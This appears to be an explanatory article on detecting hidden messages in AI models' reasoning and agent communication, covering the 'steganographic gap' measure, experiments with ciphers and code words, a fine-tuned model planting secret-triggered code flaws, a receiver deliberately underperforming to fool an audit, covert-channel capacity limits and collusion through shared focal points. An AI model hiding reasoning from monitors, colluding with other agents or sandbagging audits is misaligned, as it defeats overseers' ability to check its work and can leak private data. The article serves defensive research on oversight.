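An auditor who suspects that the sampler hides messages can use the model's own probabilities as a baseline for what an honest sender would write. This doesn't work when the auditor suspects the model itself, because if training has taught the model to reason in code, its probabilities already include that code. Comparing the model with itself always gives a relative entropy of zero.

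To collect a sample of harmless reasoning for comparison, an auditor would already have to know which reasoning is harmless, a requirement Anwar and colleagues call circular. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes used strange words in its chain of thought, and it is unclear whether they were a harmless by-product of training or an attempt at a code. A monitor that looks for odd text may therefore flag harmless reasoning and miss a code that reads normally.

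### Usable information

Mutual information can't be used to compare how much a text helps two different readers, because it ignores whether each reader can decode the text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an analyst who can't break the cipher learns nothing about them.

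Let Z be the text, Y the fact to predict and V the set of prediction methods available to a reader. Each method f turns what the reader sees into a probability for every possible value of Y. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available method:

H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[Z](Y) ]

The usable information is the amount by which the text reduces that uncertainty, with ∅ standing for no text:

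I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

V must include the option of ignoring the text, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. For a reader with limited abilities, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the opponent's plans, but it lets the analyst read those plans.

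Anwar and colleagues replace surprise with any score u that the auditor cares about, such as the share of correct answers. They do this partly because comparisons between the probabilities of different language models are unreliable. If X is the question and d is a method of answering it, the best achievable score is

U_V(Y|X,Z) = max over d in V of E[ u(Y, d[X,Z]) ]

and the usable information is the improvement that the text brings:

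I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X)

With accuracy as the score, this is the number of percentage points that the text adds.

### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the comparison reader's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_comparison

Dividing by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_comparison / I_receiver

Here is an example in which both readers start with the same accuracy.

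| | Receiver | Comparison reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the text | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy with the text | 90% | 55% |
| Usable information | 50 points | 15 points |

The gap is 50 − 15 = 35 points, and the normalised gap is 35/50 = 0.7, which means the comparison reader misses 70% of the benefit the receiver gets from the text.

The normalised gap can be misleading on its own. If a text raised the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 42% and didn't help the comparison reader at all, the normalised gap would be 1, its maximum, even though the gap is only 2 points. Such a small gap is also hard to measure. With 100 questions per reader, the 35-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, even if the auditor knows the starting accuracies exactly. The auditor would need nearly 5,000 questions per reader for a 2-point gap to exceed two standard errors.

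The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, not on its length in bits. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides the task, while a watermark that only identifies the model's maker produces none.

### Tests with built-in codes

Current models have limited skill at reasoning in coded text, so Anwar and colleagues added the codes themselves. Their simplest test used Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. Acting as the receiver, the model answered 32% of the problems correctly without this reasoning and 91% with it. The comparison reader got the same reasoning with a random share of the words in Rot13.

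| Share of words in Rot13 | Gap, comparison reader is the same model | Gap, comparison reader has 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 point | −19 points |
| 25% | 5 points | −3 points |
| 50% | 24 points | 25 points |
| 100% | 59 points | 59 points |

The results for the same model confirm that the measure responds to a gap the researchers created themselves. However, an auditor who relied on the smaller model as the reader would have missed the code. That model solved only 15% of the problems unaided, so it gained more from plain reasoning than the receiver did, and the gap was still negative when a quarter of the words were in code.

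The result also depends on the question the auditor asks. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so for this test the researchers had spelled out the numbers as words. When they kept the digits, the comparison reader could still find the answers, and the gap stayed below 1 point even with every word in code. They then planted remarks about being in an evaluation in about half of the texts and asked the readers which texts contained one. The gap on that question was 45 points.

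Another test used code words for coin flips. One small Qwen model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another learned those words plus "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When a model that had learned none of these words read the four-word code, the normalised gap was 0.92. When the reader had learned two of the four, the gap was 0.29. But when the reader had learned neither word of the two-word code, the gap was 0.70, even though two words were unfamiliar in both cases. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap for each reader and code, and can't infer it from the number of unfamiliar words.

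When the comparison reader had more time to reason, it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant, and the gap narrowed. The paraphraser trained to translate the four-word code cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06 by raising the comparison reader's gain from 3.5 points to 48, while the receiver's gain stayed at 51.

### When the comparison reader refuses

In a more realistic test, the model produced the coded reasoning itself. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on reasoning written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. They then gave it programming tasks in which it also had to plant a flaw triggered by one secret input. In the audit, each reader had to find the secret input from the coded reasoning. The comparison readers included an ordinary GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.

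| Training examples | Receiver's gain | Gap with GPT-4.1 | Gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 points | −4.6 points | 15.2 points |
| 3,000 | 81.4 points | 7.9 points | 39.3 points |
| 4,000 | 88.5 points | 7.0 points | 43.9 points |
| 5,000 | 86.7 points | 9.0 points | 56.3 points |
| 6,000 | 23.5 points | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |

The cipher was weak, since the ordinary GPT-4.1 could read most of it. GPT-5 did much worse, but often because it returned an empty reply when given the coded text. The researchers suspect that its safety training discouraged it from processing such text, so refusal probably explains much of the gap. An auditor who used only GPT-5 would have greatly overestimated how well the cipher hid the secret.

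The paper says the gap increases steadily with training for every comparison reader, but its figures are less regular. After 6,000 training examples, the receiver found the secret in less than a quarter of cases. GPT-5 never found it, so the normalised gap reached 1, its highest value, even though the gap in points had more than halved.

### Open and hidden codes

The researchers also measured the gap for the six loan-summary codes from their paraphrasing tests. The receiver always made the correct decision, while a comparison reader trained on ordinary summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time, so every code produced a gap of 27 to 52 points. Part of the largest gap was an artefact: the summaries with coded headings were longer and more hedged than the comparison reader's training summaries, and it tended to approve the loan whatever the finances. After it rewrote the summaries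 in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to 35.

In a separate loan test, where Welsh applicants were always accepted and English ones always rejected, a model learned to write favourably about the Welsh applicants and unfavourably about the English ones. The original model, without this training, judged the loans from these summaries as accurately as the trained model, at about 88%. Because the original model had started from a lower accuracy, it improved more, which made the gap negative. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was not hidden, because any capable model can read tone.

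However, one of the six codes also paired favourable wording with acceptance, and its gap was 28 points. The two tests used different models and prompts, but the choice of comparison reader probably matters too. A favourable tone may lead a general model to approve a loan, while a reader trained on ordinary summaries has learned to rely on other details. So the same kind of code can count as open or hidden depending on which reader the auditor chooses.

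### Can it catch perfectly secure hiding?

Anwar and colleagues say that their method can detect even perfectly secure steganography, and in principle it can. In the earlier example, the sender writes "warm" or "mild" depending on a message bit and a key bit. Suppose the message bit says whether a delivery will come on Monday or Tuesday, which are equally likely. A reader without the key guesses the right day half the time, with or without the text. The receiver, who has the key, goes from 50% accuracy without the text to 100% with it. The gap is therefore 50 points and the normalised gap is 1, even though the text follows the honest distribution exactly.

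This doesn't contradict the proof of undetectability because, as with replay verification, the auditor sees more than the text. Here, the auditor also sees the answers of a receiver who has the key.

The researchers show that Cachin's definition of security is a special case of theirs. In this case, the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, when honest and hiding senders are equally likely. A receiver who always knows gains 50 points over guessing. The best possible reader without the key gains half the total variation distance between the two senders, so

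normalised gap = 1 − TV(C, S).

The sender who overuses "large" has a distance of 0.3 for a single word and a normalised gap of 0.7, while a perfectly secure sender has a distance of zero and a normalised gap of 1.

But none of the paper's experiments used a distribution-preserving scheme. Its codes ranged from gibberish to slanted loan summaries, and the researchers controlled every receiver. The claim therefore rests on the theoretical argument, which is sound but applies only if an auditor can question the receiver while it still has its key.

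The auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to both readers, and observe their responses without letting them do damage. A model's chain of thought suits this well, because the sender and receiver are the same model and its operator can run it in a sandbox. For messages between two agents, the operator would have to copy the receiving agent with its memory and files, since the key might be in them. If the receiver is a customer of a compromised server, or a friend with the same open model, the auditor usually can't run the receiver.

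Access to models' internals also helps undo the effects of hidden communication. In Kaur and colleagues' simulated auctions, increasing that access from a quarter to three quarters improved the recovery of normal bidding by 58 percentage points.

### Choosing the comparison reader

A copy of the suspected model is equally capable, but it can also read the code, so the gap would be about zero. A different model is less likely to be able to read the code but may be better or worse at the task. An earlier version of the suspected model is a natural choice if the code arose in later training. But that training may also have made the model better at the task, which could produce a gap without any code.

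Anwar and colleagues give an example of such a false alarm. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text is a number equal to Y plus random noise. A receiver who answers 1 whenever the number is above one half is right 69% of the time. A comparison reader who can't learn this rule and always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, even though nobody has hidden anything. The researchers recommend using several comparison readers, because a gap that persists with more capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

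This measure can also miss hidden messages when the comparison reader is very capable. In the earlier test with 50 pictures, Astra recovered five more of Fable's messages than a fresh copy of Fable did. Assuming neither could guess a message without its picture, the gap is −10 points, so by this measure Fable hid nothing from Astra. A person might still have seen only a picture. If the aim is to keep reasoning readable to people, the researchers suggest using people as the comparison readers, or models that approximate their understanding.

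In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) need no comparison reader. They corrupt one hidden value and check whether the error carries through to the model's answer. An auditor would have to know the code to do this.

### Messages that the audit misses

Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap can be exactly zero even when a text contains a hidden message. Their proofs assume that both readers are equally good at using everything openly in the text, so these cases would go undetected even with a perfectly matched comparison reader.

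One theorem shows that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but does produce one on a task outside the list. In the delivery example, an auditor who tested only whether the text helped readers solve maths problems would find no gap, because knowing the day of a delivery doesn't help with maths.

A longer list of tasks still helps, because each new task can only reduce the set of messages that escape detection. A message that produces no gap on any listed task gives the receiver no advantage on those tasks under the conditions of the audit. An auditor should therefore start with tasks tied to the most harmful outcomes. A company worried about sabotaged software could test whether a text helps the receiver find a hidden flaw, as in the GPT-4.1 experiment.

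The other theorem concerns information missing from the audit. Suppose the receiver wants to know Y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. W is a separate coin flip, also recorded as 0 or 1. The hidden message encodes only whether Y and W are equal.

| | Receiver's accuracy | Comparison reader's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit without W | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Audit with W | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

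The receiver can work out Y exactly from the message and W, but without W, even the receiver learns nothing from the message, because Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In practice, W could be a web page or file that exists in deployment but not in the audit, or the model's belief about whether it is in a test. A result of zero therefore applies only to the conditions the auditor reproduced.

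Both theorems assume that the auditor can measure each reader's best performance. A receiver that recognises the audit might deliberately perform badly to shrink the measured gap. Ignoring the text entirely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to match the comparison reader's performance. To make this harder, the researchers suggest keeping that reader's identity secret or using several readers.

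### Effects that come too late

The method also works only if the hidden message has an effect during the test. Anwar and colleagues consider this its main security weakness, because a receiver might store the information and act on it much later. Schroeder de Witt, who also worked on the proposal, wrote in June 2026 that the method's value as a safeguard depends on whether the effects can be observed in time to prevent harm.

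An operator who controls both agents can gain some time by holding each message, testing it on a copy of the receiving agent, and delivering it only if the test finds no gap. This would work best for messages that prompt an immediate action, such as a bid in an auction or a change to a program. But it would delay every message, and a test with too few questions could miss a small gap.

Some harm occurs before the receiver does anything visible. If a personal assistant leaks a diagnosis to a cloud agent, the patient loses privacy as soon as the agent decodes it, even if an insurer doesn't refuse cover until months later. If a compromised server leaks a cryptographic key to a customer, the first effect the owner sees may be someone using the key.

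## Does a smaller channel mean less harm?

An operator who can't reliably detect a hidden message before it does damage can still limit how much information it can carry. Computer security has relied on such limits for half a century, assuming that smaller leaks do less harm. That assumption is safe for some secrets but badly wrong for others.

### Lampson's bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program's owner must not learn the data but has to receive a bill, and the program could hide some of the data in the amount. The customer can tell from wrong results that the program works badly, but usually has no sign of a leak.

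The confinement problem is how to stop such a program from leaking. Lampson listed several other routes, such as leaving a file for the program's owner to find, or varying the load on the computer so that another program could measure the slowdowns. He used "covert channel" only for routes like the slowdowns, which nobody designed to carry information, and called the bill a legitimate channel. Hidden messages in an agent's ordinary replies also use a legitimate channel in this sense.

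Cutting the program off from everything else would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into the channel. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse it. An operator who fixes a sampler's seed applies a similar idea to a model's random choices. Because enforcement can take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity, which is less demanding, for customers who can tolerate some leakage. Legitimate channels can be narrowed too. Restricting the form of the bill cuts what it can carry to "a few bits or tens of bits".

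### Spending one bit on the worst fact

In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt argued that limiting the number of bits a channel can carry does not necessarily limit harm if the sender and receiver reason strategically. Suppose a customer's record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts and the bill can carry one bit. A program that picks a fact at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the most damaging one. A strategic program would leak that one, which might be whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

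The owner has to know which fact the bit refers to. If both parties would pick the same fact as the obvious one to send, they don't need to use any capacity to name it, and the bill only has to carry the answer. The leak is at most one bit in either case, so the capacity limit holds, but the harm is very different.

One could object that this is just compression, which capacity limits have always allowed for. Schroeder de Witt largely accepts that description. The limit is still correct, and the mistake is to infer from it that the harm must be small. According to the note, that inference is justified only if a designer can show at least one of three things:

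- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too few expectations to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The condition on capacity is strict for rare facts, because they have little entropy. If 1% of patients have a diagnosis, identifying them takes only about 0.08 bits per patient, so a channel that carries 0.1 bits per patient could reveal every case. Even behind a canonical interface, an agent could send an invalid message for exactly those patients. If the gate rejected no other messages, its rejection rate would be only 1%, but the rejections would identify every patient with the diagnosis.

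### Model weights and a diagnosis

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish between systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks and systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough for long enough. A system that holds a medical record is of the first kind, and a server that holds model weights is of the second, but the same server may also hold a short key, which even a small leak could expose.

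The table shows the smallest number of replies that could carry each secret if a 500-token reply can hide up to 250 bits, as estimated earlier, and if that capacity is cut 100-fold or 10,000-fold.

| Secret | Size | 250 bits per reply | 2.5 bits per reply | 0.025 bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | 32 billion | 3.2 trillion | 320 trillion |
| A cryptographic key | 128 bits | 1 | 52 | 5,120 |
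| A diagnosis | At most 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 40 |

At a million replies a day, the 100-fold reduction increases the time needed to steal the weights from 88 years to about 8,800. A thief who compressed the model 100-fold would still need 88 years. But the diagnosis still fits in a single reply. After the 10,000-fold reduction, it needs 40 replies, which a personal assistant sending ten messages a day would produce in four days.

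Capacity can also mislead because it is a long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel whose first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

Yet this channel delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which states how long a message a system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. For the diagnosis, an operator might ask how well a receiver could guess it after a year of messages.

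Shrinking a channel also increasingly disrupts legitimate use. In another of their examples, a database accepts an update only if all 15 users agree, so one user can signal to another by vetoing. The system can obscure this signal by making votes fail at random. By their formulas, a 10% failure rate cuts the signal from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an update that no one vetoes then takes about five attempts on average to pass. At a 20% failure rate, the signal falls to 0.03 bits per attempt and such an update takes an average of 28 attempts.

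### What earlier research had established

Researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, had already stopped treating all bits as equally harmful. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, measure a leak by what an adversary gains from it, which may come from guessing just one property of a secret. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of acting on guess w when the secret is x. If the adversary thinks each secret x has probability π(x), the best expected gain before any message is

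V = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x).

After a message, the adversary updates the probabilities and chooses again. The leak is the improvement, averaged over the possible messages.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this work but says its models specify in advance what the adversary wants, whereas strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact themselves. However, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a theorem from this work that already covers that choice, because it holds for every non-negative gain function. It implies that a channel with K possible messages can multiply the adversary's expected gain by at most K, so one bit can at most double it, whichever fact the sender picks.

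So capacity limits harm, but only by limiting how many times a leak can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. If the weights were a terabyte of random bits, a thief could guess them with probability 2^(−8,000,000,000,000), and doubling that would achieve nothing, whereas doubling a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact makes the guess certain. Alvim and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing one user's password, when the attacker can choose which user, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow 1,024-fold, but only the second increase is useful to an attacker.

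Even the ratio has no limit if the receiver can lose by guessing wrong. Suppose an insurer saves $10,000 by refusing cover to a patient with the diagnosis and loses $500 by refusing anyone else. If 1% of patients have the diagnosis, refusing everyone would lose an average of $395 per patient, so without more information the insurer refuses nobody and gains nothing. With one bit per patient for whether they have the diagnosis, it can refuse only those who do and gain an average of $100 per patient.

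An unreliable hint can also be valuable. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. The best guess is still "no cancer", so the test leaks nothing by a measure that counts only correct guesses. But for someone who values finding a patient 124 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy person, the test raises the expected gain by 83%.

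### Can shared expectations replace an agreement?

Economists call a choice that stands out to everyone a focal point. Two people trying to name the same number from 1 to 100 would match 1% of the time if they chose at random, but they often do better by picking 1, 50 or 100. Schroeder de Witt's argument depends on the sender and receiver finding a harmful fact this way.

Sharing a focal point gives the parties a limited advantage. Naming one of 1,000 facts takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so parties who don't share a focal point need about 11 bits instead of one. Eleven bits would not fit in Lampson's one-bit bill but would fit easily in a reply that can hide 250 bits. An attacker who has tampered with both agents can also choose in advance which fact they will communicate.

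Experiments suggest that models share focal points, but unevenly. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players succeed by choosing the same answer without communicating. When told to coordinate, a group of seven open models did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, mostly on questions where culture mattered. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first answer in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

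Agents without an agreement also have to find a way to send the answer. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested whether one copy of a model could tell another which of two words was the target, when both knew the rules but had no agreed code. Guessing would score 25%. Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could signal openly. When the sender had to be discreet, and any signal that a simple checker noticed counted as a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92% and the other six scored between 5% and 64%. The checker stood in for a casual reader, so a monitor looking for signals might catch more. Models from different families coordinated less well.

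Neither experiment tests the whole mechanism. The models that Aharon and colleagues studied chose from short lists and had no secret to send, while Shirnin and Kudelya told both copies what the signal would be about. Strategic agents would have to pick the same damaging fact out of a private record and then convey it. A designer would still be unwise to rely on agents failing to coordinate, because one model already coordinates well and an explicit agreement saves agents few bits.

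### What a low limit still achieves

Capacity limits are still the best protection against bulk theft, and more generally they work when the harm is spread over many facts. A sender with ten bits for a record of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts can reveal only ten of them. The sender also has to choose which ten to send now, although the receiver may later need others.

Low capacity also slows a leak, which helps if the secret can expire. At 0.025 bits per reply, 1,000 replies can leak at most about 25 bits of a 128-bit key. If the owner replaces the key every 1,000 replies, the thief still has about 2¹⁰³ possibilities to try, far too many for any computer. For a secret that can't be replaced, such as a patient's diagnosis, the delay only postpones the harm.

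Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as agents improve, because better monitors mostly help to find channels and reduce their capacity, while better agents do more harm with the capacity that remains. This is plausible, but some safeguards hold however capable the agent is. For example, an agent can't hide information in a bill that the customer calculates, or leak a record it has never seen.

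### Withholding data

Lampson's cautious customer gives a program access only to the data it needs. For agents that handle personal information, this is better protection than a narrow channel, because an agent can't leak information it never receives. In Pandey and colleagues' example of a personal assistant and a cloud agent, the user could have one assistant read the health records and a second, which never sees them, handle all contact with the cloud agent. If the two assistants have to exchange something, such as an appointment time, a fixed format can keep that exchange small.

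AgenticOS, the operating system that Zhao and colleagues propose, would enforce this kind of separation. Before an agent starts, it must declare which documents it will read, which tools it will use and where it will send its output. The system then creates only the connections on that list. Passwords and keys stay with the gateway, which uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent can't leak them no matter how much data its replies could hide.

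The system also labels data by source. Its rules can block output from a labelled source, remove sensitive parts or ask a person to approve it. Only blocking reliably stops a well-hidden message, because neither a program nor a person can detect it. The label would have to apply to everything the agent writes after reading the record, even text that looks harmless.

Withholding a fact doesn't help much if the agent can infer it from other data. A list of prescriptions may reveal a diagnosis, and Alvim and colleagues point out that even a person's favourite dish could become sensitive if researchers link it to a disease. They prove that a channel's capacity also limits what it can reveal through such connections. Limiting capacity is therefore still useful as a backup when nobody can foresee which data will turn out to be sensitive.

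### Limiting what agents can do together

Some hidden messages do harm only when the receiver acts on them. An operator can limit that harm by restricting what the receiver can do, even without finding the message. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $1,000 at a time without approval. A colluding seller might use one hidden bit to tell it when to overpay, but a message of any length can't make it lose more than $1,000 at a time.

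The limit has to cover the group as well. If ten such agents act on the same signal, they can lose $10,000 while each obeys its own rule. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) identifies harm from a combination of individually authorised actions as a distinctive danger of agents. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that is permitted to read internal data, summarise it with a model and write a report. Together, these steps can carry sensitive data out of the company.

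An operator could set a shared budget for all the agents, or require a person's approval before any transfer of money, release of software or change to a live service. Approval is useful because the person judges the visible action and doesn't have to recognise the message that prompted it. But limits on action can't protect a patient's privacy.

Evidence on what works for groups of agents is thin. Chu classified 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly the attack takes effect. Only 9 of the 144 classifications were for slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, their wider network of tools and suppliers, or governance. One person did the classifying, so the exact count is uncertain.

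### Logs, bait and impersonation

An auditor can't rule out a leak from message logs, even if they know exactly how often each message should appear. But the logs show which agents were in contact, when and how often. The auditor can use this to calculate the most information that could have passed between them, and an investigator can use it to trace a harmful action back to possible senders.

An overseer can also test for collusion by posing as an agent's secret partner and seeing whether it responds. A response is strong evidence of a hidden channel, but silence is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because agents that share a key can check who sent a message and ignore an impostor. Schroeder de Witt notes that authentication makes agents more secure in some ways but harder to observe in others. An operator who issues the agents' official identities could still send test messages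 under one of them, but this wouldn't work if the agents used a private key of their own.

Another test is to plant false information, known as a honeytoken, and watch whether anyone acts on it. A strategic sender limited to one bit would ignore most bait, so the auditor should plant a fact that such a sender would choose to leak. For example, an auditor could add a fictitious patient with a serious diagnosis and check whether an insurer's offer to that patient changes. A change probably means there has been a leak, but no change doesn't rule one out, because the agents may have recognised the fake or the insurer may be waiting to act.

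Schroeder de Witt suggests that governance should also address what agents know in common and which choices stand out to them, but says it is unclear what tools could do this. One option is to use models from different families on either side of a sensitive boundary, since they coordinate less well. This would probably give only modest protection, because in the earlier picture test Astra could read most of Fable's hidden messages even though the two models come from different companies.
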